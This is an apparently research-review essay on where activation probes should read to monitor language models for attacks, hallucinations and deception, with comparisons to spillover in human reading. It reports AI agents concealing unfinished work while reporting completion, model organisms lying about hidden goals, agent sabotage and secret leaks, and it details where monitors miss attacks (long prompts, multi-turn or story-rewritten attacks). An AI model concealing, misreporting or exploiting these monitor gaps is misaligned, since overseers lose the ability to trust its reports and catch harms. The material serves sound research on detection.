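In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed almost nine in ten attacks. The probes with hard maxima and the moving average flagged too many harmless prompts. These results contradict their claim that attention weighting "suffers from overtriggering" on long inputs, the problem they present MultiMax as solving.

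Attention can miss so much because softmax gives every token some weight. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, and *q* · *h* is 6 higher at each of them than at any other token. Each then gets e⁶, or about 403, times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the request receives 89% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, it receives 0.9%, because the small weights of all the other tokens add up. For the request to keep half the weight, the difference would have to be 10.7, and training on short prompts doesn't teach the probe to make it that large.

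MultiMax's false alarms look like those that the formula for a maximum predicts. The basic version flagged 0.3% of short harmless prompts and 7.76% of long ones. A higher threshold for long prompts might have removed some of these errors, since the probe missed only 0.4% of the attacks. The false-alarm rate was much higher when the probe was trained with attention and switched to maxima afterwards. This mismatch resembles the one Sadeghi and Becker found when they applied last-token weights to every token. An attention probe can learn to ignore a harmless token by giving it little weight, but a maximum over the values doesn't use that weight.

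The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines attention with rolling windows. For a window of ten tokens ending at *t*, it computes

window score(*t*) = Σ *a*(*j*) · *v*(*j*) / Σ *a*(*j*)

where both sums run over the tokens in that window and *v*(*j*) is the value at token *j*. The monitor reports the highest window score. Since the weights are rescaled within each window, distant code can't dilute the harmful request, and a single odd token has less influence than under a pure maximum.

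Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, with 1.17% false alarms and 1.34% misses, but took 22 times as much compute. The attention probe trained on short prompts therefore failed on long ones because it did not generalise to them. A simple attention probe may be enough if the designer has the compute to train it on texts as long as those the monitor will read.

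Windows helped with the length problem, but the selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. The moving average missed only 5% and 14%, respectively, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

### Finding the informative tokens from a label on the whole text

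All the probes so far learn from a single label for each text. If the text is false, the label doesn't say which token makes it so. A family of methods called multiple-instance learning treats the text as a bag of tokens and makes an explicit assumption about how the two are related. A positive bag contains at least one positive token, and a negative bag contains none:

*y*(bag) = max over *t* of *y*(*t*)

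*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, applies this to factual statements. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words before "Latvia" have no truth value, like the opening words of the Sydney reply. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also doubt that the model always carries the signal to the last token.

Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier to whole bags, so that the most telling tokens of positive bags fall on one side of a boundary and everything else on the other.
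2. Score every token in the positive bags. Relabel a token as positive if it is among the highest-scoring ones and belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". Relabel all others as negative.
3. Ignore the bags and train a final linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.

The method trains three such probes, one for true statements, one for false statements, and one for statements that are neither because they concern invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A final stage combines their outputs.

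Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They scored each probe twice, on the last token alone and on all the tokens of the statement. Three probes trained on the last token to tell only "true" from "false" did moderately well at that position but much worse on whole statements. A three-way classifier trained on the last token did about as well as the new method at that position, but it too got worse on whole statements. The new method did equally well in both settings and transferred best to statements on other subjects.

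This is good evidence that the method learned to ignore uninformative tokens, which a monitor needs to do if it can't locate the answer in advance. It is weaker evidence against reading the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied the last-token probes to every token in a statement and took the class with the highest score at any of them, so they used weights learned at one position on all the others. The statements were also short and ended with the words that determined whether they were true, which left little room for a signal to fade.

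The method's second step uses the known boundary between the unfinished and the completed claim, so the method doesn't learn which positions to read entirely by itself. That boundary is easy to mark in a template like "The city of … is in …", but free-form training replies would need an extractor to find the answer span. The probe doesn't need the boundary after training.

Longer texts are a harder test. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, compared several detectors on factual answers about 740 tokens long. Their own design first computes 256 learned features at each token, then takes the maximum of each feature over the answer and combines the results. Like MultiMax, it can collect different evidence from different tokens. Another detector, HaMI, scores each token and averages the top 10%, which makes it less sensitive to a single freak score than a pure maximum.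 These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token linear probe | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| HaMI, top 10% of token scores | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Average of learned features | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of learned features | 0.783 | 0.739 |

Every rule for combining tokens clearly beat using only the last token on the smaller model, and all but HaMI did so on the larger one. Averaging worked surprisingly well for such long answers. One reason may be that an answer was labeled hallucinated only if at least 10% of the names, dates and other details checked in it lacked support. The label therefore depended on how much of the answer was unsupported, and averaging is better suited to measuring that than to finding a single false detail.

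On short answers, taking the maximum of learned features beat averaging in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.021 AUROC on average. The gain depended on learning the features first. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of each raw activation value instead, it did worse than averaging in nine of the 12 combinations. A single value in an activation often means little by itself, and taking each maximum separately breaks up the combinations of values that carry meaning.

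### Labels for individual tokens

A more direct approach is to tell the probe during training which tokens are wrong. A forum post, *Try training token-level probes*, describes a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Its author had Claude write questions, each with a true and a false answer. One false answer was "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." A second Claude model then marked the false tokens. After the author discarded faulty annotations, about 100 token-labeled answers remained.

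A logistic probe trained on these labels mostly gave high scores to the wrong word and low scores everywhere else, even in held-out answers. Probes trained on averages or last tokens gave diffuse scores that didn't locate the error. When the author instead labelled every token with the truth of its whole answer, the probe did badly.

The token-level probe also beat the averaged probe at classifying whole answers, although it was trained on 114 statements and the averaged one on more than 600. The two were tested on different sets, so chance may explain part of the gap. In a quick test on statements in another format, the token-level probe only partly worked. It also did poorly on names that span several tokens, where the training labels were inconsistent. Claude wrote all the answers, so the experiment didn't test whether Qwen's activations reveal an intention to lie.

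Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They built the dataset of long answers that Fujikawa and Sato later used. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to check each entity (a named person, place, date or citation), then gave every token in the entity the same label. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity has clear boundaries and a monitor can classify it as soon as it appears.

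An entity label can still be too broad. In "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained their probes on a mixture of two penalties:

loss = (1 − *ω*) · (penalty at each token) + *ω* · (penalty on the highest score in each entity)

Training starts with *ω* = 0, so every token in a false entity should score high. As *ω* rises to 1, a single high-scoring token becomes enough, and the probe can rely on the most informative one. For a supported entity, the highest score must be low, so all its tokens must score low. The second penalty is multiple-instance learning again, with the entity as the bag. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach with a small neural network in place of the linear probe.

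On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version trained together with small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90, but such additions can change what the model writes. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so trivia answers are a poor substitute for long answers as training data, even though they are easier to label.

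These scores describe single entities. At a 10% false positive rate, the better probe caught 72% of the invented entities. At that rate, an answer with 30 genuine entities would get three false flags on average, and 96% of such answers would get at least one if the errors were independent. Obeso and colleagues saw the effect of false flags when they made the model stop and decline to answer as soon as any token crossed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

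Errors in the labels also limit what the probes can learn. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 false details in Wikipedia text, Claude found 81% of them but also rejected 16% of the details they left unchanged. Many mistakes don't fit the scheme because they wrongly connect real entities. In the reply about Australia, Sydney is a real city, and only its relation to "capital" is false.

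### Do the learned weights show where the evidence is?

A designer needs to look at an attention probe's weights and value scores together to see which tokens carry evidence, because the weights alone can mislead. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a message about a jammer, a device that blocks radio signals. The value score was high at "jammer", but the highest weights fell on "research" and "purposes", where the values were low, and the probe classified the message as low-stakes. A map of the weights alone would not have shown that "jammer" suggested danger.

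Even the two together show only where the probe reads. Each activation can draw on all earlier tokens, so a high weight on a full stop may reflect a false name several words before it. If several tokens carry the same information, a probe can do about equally well by weighting any of them, so two probes with equal accuracy could highlight different words.

The probe may also have learned a feature that only correlates with the label. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. When they removed the word "emergency", the classification changed, so the word had caused the false alarm even though it wasn't evidence of high stakes. In EleutherAI's experiments, a probe trained on short biographies put its weight on words related to gender. The weights look the same whether the task is to identify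 the person's gender, for which those words are the right evidence, or their occupation, for which they are a shortcut.

The sycophancy data are similarly ambiguous. In one reply, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's false belief. That word marks both the falsehood and the agreement, so we can't tell from the weight which one the probe detects.

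Labels on individual tokens give a clearer target, but they also train the probe to pick out particular positions, so sharp localisation is partly a result of the training. One test, suggested in the forum post on the experiment, is to move all the labels by one token and train again. If the new probe highlights the neighbouring token just as sharply, the original result is little evidence of whether the model itself marks the false word. Another test is to move the false name from the end of the sentence to the beginning. If the highest weight stays at the end, the probe may have learned only where the errors appeared in its training texts.

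## Where should a monitor read when a lie has no single false word?

One word makes the Sydney reply false, so the answer span is a good place to look for the mistake. Many deceptive replies have no such word. A reply can mislead by what it leaves out, whether a sentence is a lie can depend on the conversation, and a model may select a deceptive action before it writes anything. One workaround is to ask the model a question about its reply, which produces a short answer at a known position for the monitor to read.

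### Lies of omission

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents in simulated everyday apps. In a Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions the user had asked for but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported the additions without mentioning the removals. A report like this can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

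Zhang and colleagues call this concealment. The model leaves out an important fact it already knew, and its report implies completeness or should have included that fact. They distinguish concealment from falsification, an explicit claim contradicted by the record of the agent's actions, and from equivocation, evasive wording about a known problem. Their judge model classified 414 deceptive runs, 343 as falsification, 69 as concealment and 2 as equivocation.

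A monitor cannot read activations for a sentence that the model left out. The surrounding words may carry some trace of the omission, but nothing in the text shows which of them to read. Zhang and colleagues' probes score every token of the assistant's text and keep the maximum. The falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, and a detector that combined the probes for all three types of deception reached 0.943. But 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in that test were falsifications, so these scores are almost no evidence of how well the probes detect concealment. The probes also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed transcripts that another model had written, so they could pick up only what a reader might infer from the transcript, not what only the writer knew.

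*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but barely distinguished uninstructed deception from truthful replies. The uninstructed cases misled by omission, euphemism, selective framing or invented detail. Several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did, so some of the detector's apparent errors may be due to the labels.

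### Content-defined and context-defined deception

Suppose a system prompt casts the model as a car seller and says that the brakes are worn. When a buyer asks about them, the honest reply is "The brakes need replacing" and the lie is "The brakes are fine". This is content-defined deception, because the wording of the reply separates the lie from the truth. Deception is context-defined if the reply is "The brakes are fine" in two conversations, but the system prompt describes worn brakes in one and new brakes in the other. Among Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests, role-play is content-defined and the set with the same answer in two contexts is context-defined.

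Whether a statement is a lie can also depend on the model's training. If researchers train one model to secretly promote a product and don't train another to do so, both may answer the same prompt with "I have no hidden goal", but only the first is lying.

| What separates the lie from the honest reply | Example | First reply token that can carry the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "The brakes are fine" or "The brakes need replacing", with worn brakes | "are" or "need" |
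| The context | "The brakes are fine", with worn or new brakes | "The" |
| The model's training | "I have no hidden goal", from two models | "I" |

In the last two rows, every token of the reply can carry the difference, but no particular token has to. Averaging over the reply avoids relying on a single token, but a probe can still separate the two contexts without detecting a lie. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that stated no value for the model to lie about, then pooled the activations over them. Probes on the pooled activations could still distinguish which instruction the model had received. The high scores on Bajwa and Poesio's context-defined set may have the same explanation.

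Content-defined examples have the opposite weakness, because a sentence can be false without being a lie. *Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on sarcasm, on a "wrong answers only" game, on characters such as a medieval peasant, and on deceptive lines that the model was only reciting or translating. The probes often flagged these harmless replies.

A model can also encode a decision before it writes the words that carry it out. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. The study tested ordinary decisions about tools rather than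 deception, so it shows only that an intention to deceive could appear this early.

### Making a critical word with a question

A follow-up question gives the monitor a fixed place to read. After the reply about the brakes, the monitor adds "Did you respond truthfully?" and reads the activations at the answer, "Yes" or "No". Whether that answer is true depends on the earlier reply. A question can also turn an omission into a false statement. If the Spotify user asks, "Did you do everything I asked?", the answer "Yes" is false.

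In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then keep denying it. They then asked each model whether it had lied, and trained a probe on the activation at its "yes" or "no". An honest model and one that keeps up its lie both say "no", so the lie can't be detected from the word alone.

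Cooney and colleagues compared this probe with one that averages its scores over the reply, ignoring any reasoning. They used instructed lies and also lies from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gets 0.5. These are medians:

| Where the probe reads | Instructed lies, balanced accuracy | Instructed lies, AUROC | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, AUROC |
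|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Both probes got much worse on trained lies. The follow-up probe lost less balanced accuracy, but the two had the same AUROC, so its advantage seems to come from where the threshold fell and not from ranking the replies better. The probes also learned from different examples, so even this difference may not be due to token position.

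In one further test, a system prompt told the model the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 in balanced accuracy, while the averaged probe scored close to chance.

### The FIBS study

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a much larger set of follow-up answers to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as final replies with at least one statement that the model believes to be false. That definition would exclude the Spotify report if every sentence in it were true, but would include a false "Yes" to a question about the report.

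Their dataset, *Falsehoods in Broad Settings* (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts, half of them with a knowing falsehood in the final reply. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a question and answer added at the end. With "Did you answer accurately?" as the question, there are four combinations:

| First reply | Added answer | Label of the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | Honest |
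| Honest | "No" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "No" | Honest |

This is the same crossed design as in the scuba-diving sentences. "Yes" and an earlier lie each appear under both labels, so neither alone predicts the label. The probe has to detect whether the answer fits the first reply.

The study compares four kinds of probe, all using the same six layers. A linear probe and a small neural network read only the full stop after "Yes", which is the last token before the end-of-turn marker. The other two read all of the last user turn and the last assistant turn. One, called EFC, uses the average of the activations and how they vary together across tokens. The other, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends across tokens and layers.

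Once the monitor adds a follow-up question, the final exchange contains only that question and its short answer, so even the wide window leaves out "The brakes are fine". The probes can get information about that reply only if the model's attention carries it to the later tokens.

#### The contrast score

In use, the researchers usually write the answer themselves, a practice called prefilling. This lets them read the same conversation twice, once with each answer:

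contrast score = score after "Yes" − score after "No"

The order of subtraction is reversed for questions where "No" would be the lie, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"

The subtraction removes whatever the conversation adds to both scores. Suppose each score is *c* plus a signal, where *c* depends on the conversation's topic and style, and the signal is +*d* if the added answer is false and −*d* if it is true. After a lie, "Yes" is false, so the contrast is (*c* + *d*) − (*c* − *d*) = 2*d*, and after an honest reply it is −2*d*.

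For example, suppose *d* is 1, an honest reply on an alarming topic has *c* = 3, and a lie on a dull topic has *c* = 0. A monitor that reads only after "Yes" scores the honest reply 2 and the lie 1, which is the wrong order. Their contrast scores are −2 and 2, which rank them correctly. The cancellation is exact only if the conversation shifts both scores equally.

#### Two models, one denial

The clearest test of lies that don't show in the text uses two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5% and caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

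No text monitor could do this from the denials alone. But the two sets of activations come from different models, so in principle the probe could have detected which model it was reading. Two further tests make this less likely. One compared each organism's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. Across eight organisms, the axial probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to nearly 1, with a median of 0.91.

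The other test used a model organism that promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but has no such goal with free users. One line of the system prompt identifies the type of user. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and flagged only 2% of the same model's denials to free users.

#### Does a wider window help?

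With a follow-up, probes that read only the last token detected the hidden-goal denials about as well as probes that read the whole exchange. The median AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.89 for the two last-token probes and 0.90 and 0.91 for the two whole-exchange probes. This is plausible because the activation at the final full stop can already contain information from all of a very short exchange.

The wide-window probes consistently did better in another test, where a hint pressured the model into giving an answer it didn't believe. Both scored 0.98 at detecting sabotage by the agent Kimi K3, while the linear probe scored 0.89 and the neural network 0.94.

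Each of these comparisons changes more than the window. On Kimi K3, the axial probe has about 8 million parameters and the linear probe about 43,000. The neural network is a fairer comparison, since it has twice as many parameters as EFC and still scored lower. However, its training settings were tuned on a different model and suited Kimi K3 poorly. These results therefore at most suggest that a wide window helps.

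The study also compares reading after a follow-up with reading the original answer. Models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a judge model labeled each answer deceptive or truthful. On the larger Qwen models, every probe did better with a follow-up and the contrast score. With this method, all four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model with 9 billion parameters or more.

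But a monitor doesn't always need a follow-up. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven organisms when it read the hidden-goal denials directly, with the reasoning left in. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe got 0.75 on organisms from the same family. The reasoning in the denial transcripts states the hidden goal, so it may account for some of the axial probe's success.

### What a follow-up answer can miss

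The wording of the question matters most for small models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three questions on agents, a probe's AUROC varied by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen models with 9 billion or more. The most specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", usually worked best. It improved the linear probe by 0.12 on Kimi K3 in one set of long tasks. But a designer may not know in advance what kind of misconduct to ask about.

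A question can also be ambiguous. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether their last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, and tells them to "focus purely on factual accuracy". Without that instruction, a model might instead judge whether the response was harmful.

The larger limitation is that the monitor tests a later answer, not the original statement. Suppose a model mistakenly says that Australia's capital is Sydney, and the follow-up question leads it to work out that the capital is Canberra. A prefilled "Yes, I answered truthfully" is now a knowing falsehood, and a probe could rightly flag it, even though the original reply was an honest error. The follow-up question can't change the activations at "Sydney", because they depend only on that token and the ones before it, but the monitor doesn't read those activations.

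The text before the question can also change the score. The axial probe did worst on an organism trained to give wrong answers to maths questions and deny doing so, with an AUROC of 0.63. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the organism's behaviour in the previous turn, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suspect that without the example, the model may not have held the relevant belief about itself when it answered. A low score could therefore mean that the model is honest, or that nothing in the conversation has activated its belief about the hidden behaviour.

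Reading the activations may also add little beyond the model's own answer to the follow-up. The researchers compared the probe with a simpler score based on the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" to the follow-up. On the hidden-goal denials, this score had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the axial probe. But the probes had a clear advantage on the political answers, where the simpler score ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models.

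### Reasoning, tool calls or the final reply?

An agent's output may contain pages of reasoning, dozens of tool calls and a short final report. The reasoning is an attractive place to read because it comes before the agent acts. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) reports on a linear probe trained on reasoning activations to predict whether the final reply would be unsafe. The probe did better than monitors that read the reasoning as text, and it worked even on early parts of it.

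*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) compared where probes should read when an agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, and another agent presses it to reveal the secret. The agent often refuses several times before giving in. One probe reads the last prompt token before each of the agent's actions, and another takes the highest score over the agent's private reasoning. On new test runs of gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 and the last-prompt probe 0.82. The size of this gap is uncertain because the test contained only 26 leaks and the gap was just 0.02 during development (0.93 against 0.91).

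The signal faded quickly with distance from the leak. In development runs on Qwen3-32B, the last-prompt probe scored 0.96 for whether the agent would leak in its next output, 0.75 one step earlier, and 0.53 for whether it would ever leak. When Raghav changed the rules to allow sharing, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the probe mainly detects a coming disclosure, whether or not it breaks a rule.

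Reading the reasoning can also raise false alarms, because a model may consider a bad action and reject it. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studied models that reason in a short series of activation vectors instead of words. In one pattern, the early vectors resembled misaligned reasoning, but the later ones moved back towards normal and the final answer was acceptable. A monitor that keeps the highest score would wrongly flag such a case.

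The case for relying on written reasoning has also weakened. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observed that models that deceived strategically mostly said so in their reasoning, and struggled to take complex actions otherwise. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to evidence from 2026 that models can do more without written reasoning. Their results on leaving earlier reasoning in the context are mixed. Leaving it in improved detection of answers given under pressure from a hint, but the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 98% to 100% of deceptive cases and only 60% to 74% of honest ones. When the probes monitored agents, leaving the reasoning in lowered the AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron model and changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest.

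For harmful actions, the tool call is a natural place to ask a question. Hollinsworth and colleagues add their follow-up question directly after each call, before its result, so a monitor could hold the action until it has a score. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on 14 sabotage scenarios. But a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss ordinary replies at the end of a turn, which made up 44% of the leaks from Qwen3-32B in Raghav's development runs.

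To catch false or incomplete reports, a monitor must also read the final reply. The Spotify agent made exactly the additions the user wanted, and the deception began when it left the removals out of its report. A monitor that read a follow-up question after each tool call could have passed every action. A question after the report, such as whether the agent had done everything the user asked, would target the omission directly, but AgentDecept didn't test this.

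## How far does a signal carry over to later tokens?

A probe that reads the full stop after "Yes" can detect an earlier lie only because later tokens carry information from earlier ones. This carry-over can also mislead a monitor that scores every token, since a high score at a true word may come from a false word just before it. Researchers who study human reading call a similar problem spillover, and have developed several ways to measure and correct for it.

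### Spillover in reading

In self-paced reading, people can press the button for the next word before they finish processing the current one. The remaining work then delays their next press, so a hard word can lengthen the time recorded for the easy word after it. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues define spillover as the effect of a word's properties on reading behaviour at later words (*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, 2023). The classic reference is Mitchell's 1984 evaluation of reading tasks.

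Smith and Levy (2013) measured how far the slowdown from an unpredictable word extends, using eye-tracking data from ten people who each read about 51,500 words of newspaper text and self-paced reading times from 35 students who read shorter passages. They estimated how predictable each word was with a simple language model. In the eye-tracking data, people slowed down on the unpredictable word and the next one. In the self-paced data, they slowed down only on the three words after the unpredictable one.

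The total slowdown across all the affected words was nearly the same with both methods. A researcher who measured only the unpredictable word would have found an effect in eye-tracking and none in self-paced reading, although readers seem to have done about as much extra work in both.

In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) predicted each word's reading time from the length, frequency and surprisal of that word and the three before it. They then left out one word's surprisal at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The table gives the drop in log-likelihood in hundredths of a nat, so a larger number means that the word's surprisal contributed more to the prediction. Values in brackets were not statistically significant.

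| Dataset | Method | Three words back | Two words back | Previous word | Current word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Self-paced | 0.33 | 0.47 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Natural Stories | Self-paced | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 1.54 |
| Provo | Eye-tracking | (0.07) | (0.18) | 0.83 | 3.22 |
| Dundee | Eye-tracking | (0.00) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

All three previous words affected reading times in self-paced reading, but only the last one or two did in eye-tracking. In the Brown data, the previous word mattered about five times as much as the current one. Smith and Levy used the same self-paced data, so the two studies don't independently confirm such a long delay. In Natural Stories, the current word mattered most, so the delay can vary even within one method.

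How far a signal carries over also depends on the property being measured. Pimentel and colleagues tested contextual entropy, which measures how uncertain the next word is before the reader sees it. A word's own entropy helped predict its reading time in three of the four datasets, but adding the entropies of earlier words didn't consistently improve the predictions. Surprisal did spill over to later words in the same readers and texts. Similarly, carry-over measured for an error probe may not hold for a deception probe on the same model.

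### A task that keeps effects local

The Maze task reduces spillover by making it hard for readers to move on before they have processed a word. At each step, the reader sees the next word of the sentence beside a distractor that doesn't fit, and has to choose between them. Choosing correctly requires relating the word to the sentence so far, so more of the processing happens before the button press.

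Writing distractors was laborious until Boyce, Futrell and Levy (2020) automated it with language-processing software. They found that the method located known ambiguity effects much more precisely. *A-maze of Natural Stories* (Boyce and Levy, 2023) applied it to whole stories and found that response times closely followed the properties of the current word, with little spillover. Pimentel and colleagues found effects of three previous words in self-paced reading of the same stories, so the difference came from the task rather than the text.

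Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that self-paced readers press the button before they have finished processing a word. They computed surprisal from each layer of a language model by converting its activations directly into next-word probabilities. On the same stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers predicted self-paced times about three times as well as surprisal from the last fifth, whereas the last fifth predicted Maze times about 20 times as well as the first. They suggest that self-paced times capture only an early stage of processing.

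Duff (2024) warns that a slow response in the Maze task can reflect time spent reading the distractor. Witzel, Witzel and Forster compared two versions of the task with self-paced reading and eye-tracking. They found that Maze effects were more localised, except in sentences where difficulty depended on when a reader takes a clause to be complete.

A follow-up question to a language model resembles the Maze task in that the model needs its judgement of the earlier reply at a known token. But it is useful only if information from the earlier reply reaches the answer, whereas the Maze task is meant to keep earlier words from affecting the measurement.

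### The last word of a sentence

Readers slow down at the end of a sentence or clause, and the words that tend to appear there don't fully explain why. *Analyzing Wrap-Up Effects through an Information-Theoretic Lens* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1989 experiment in which people looked at a word for longer when it ended a clause than when it didn't.

Just and Carpenter proposed an explanation in 1980 that they called sentence wrap-up. At the end of a sentence, readers look for what any unresolved pronouns refer to, work out how the clauses relate, and try to resolve any remaining inconsistencies. On this view, some of the time spent on the last word is due to earlier words. This is the usual reason for not measuring ERPs at the last word.

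In *The Sentence Wrap-up Dogma* (2018), Stowe, Kaan and colleagues argue that this caution has gone too far. They accept that something changes at the end of a sentence. One study they describe found that memory for exact wording fell by about 30% across a sentence boundary, even when the number of intervening words stayed the same. But they found little evidence that the last position distorts ERPs. Sentence endings produce a positive wave, but no study had linked its size to anything that should make wrap-up harder, and the wave didn't change the brain's response to errors.

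Stowe and colleagues consider judgement tasks a clearer danger. When people had to decide whether each sentence was acceptable, they spent longer on the last word of acceptable sentences than on the last word of sentences that had already become unacceptable, presumably because they had already made their decision about the unacceptable ones. Researchers also can't always avoid the last word, as in Japanese, where the verb comes at the end.

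Meister and colleagues tested whether the slowdown depends on what came earlier in the sentence. They summarised the surprisal *s* of the words so far as

INF(*k*) = Σ over *t* of *s*(*t*)ᵏ

With *k* = 0 this sum is the number of words, and with *k* = 1 it is their total surprisal. Larger values of *k* give extra weight to the most surprising words. For example, four words with surprisals of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same total surprisal as four with 1, 1, 1 and 9, but with *k* = 2 the sums are 36 and 84.

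Adding this measure often improved predictions of reading times at the end of a sentence or clause, but helped much less in the middle. Reading times were longer when the measure was higher. Setting *k* above 1 gave the best predictions in most datasets, though often by less than the margin of error. The improvement was in addition to ordinary spillover, which the predictions already accounted for by including the properties of the words just before the last one. The results fit the idea that readers return to earlier difficulties at the end of a sentence or clause, but the smaller datasets were noisy, and the analysis can't show that surprising words caused the slowdown.

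These results suggest that a measurement at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence, so it may show that something was wrong but not which word. A monitor could still read full stops, but its weights and threshold should be fitted to them, and its alarm should apply to the sentence rather than to the last word.

### How a language model carries information forward

A signal carries over to later tokens through attention. If the probe detects a feature at "Sydney" and attention copies that feature to the comma and "lovely", the score stays high at those tokens even though they add nothing false.

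This differs from spillover in human reading, where a reader is still processing one word while looking at the next. In self-paced reading, a word's effect on reading time can be missing at the word itself. Copying information to the comma leaves the activations at "Sydney" intact, so it doesn't weaken the monitor's signal there.

Copying also doesn't have to fade with distance. *Revenge of the Fallen* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) notes that a transformer has perfect access to its representations of all earlier words within its context window. By contrast, many theories of human comprehension hold that people keep only a compressed and partly inaccurate version of what they have read. The contrast is not absolute, since people can find a word easier to process up to 45 minutes after first reading it.

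A transformer could therefore pick up the trace of an error 200 tokens later, when the topic returns to the capital, without storing it at any of the words in "lovely place to visit". The recurrent language models that Michaelov and colleagues also studied have to keep information in a fixed-size memory that they update at every word. Carry-over in such models should look more like the human kind, at least in that a trace can't skip the words in between.

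Later tokens may carry information about the city rather than about the falsehood. Continuing with "a lovely place to visit" requires the information that the subject is a city, and perhaps which city, but not that it is the wrong answer. If a probe partly responds to the name "Sydney", its score could stay high on these tokens even if they carry no information about the falsehood.

#### Information gathered at punctuation

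Models seem to collect information at punctuation marks. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) that models summarise sentiment at tokens such as commas, which express none themselves. On a set of film reviews, removing the sentiment direction from the activations at every token reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark replaced the activations at the punctuation ending a true statement with those from a false one, which made the model more likely to label the true statement false. Both experiments changed the model's output, so they show that the model was using the information stored at punctuation, which a probe's success alone wouldn't show.

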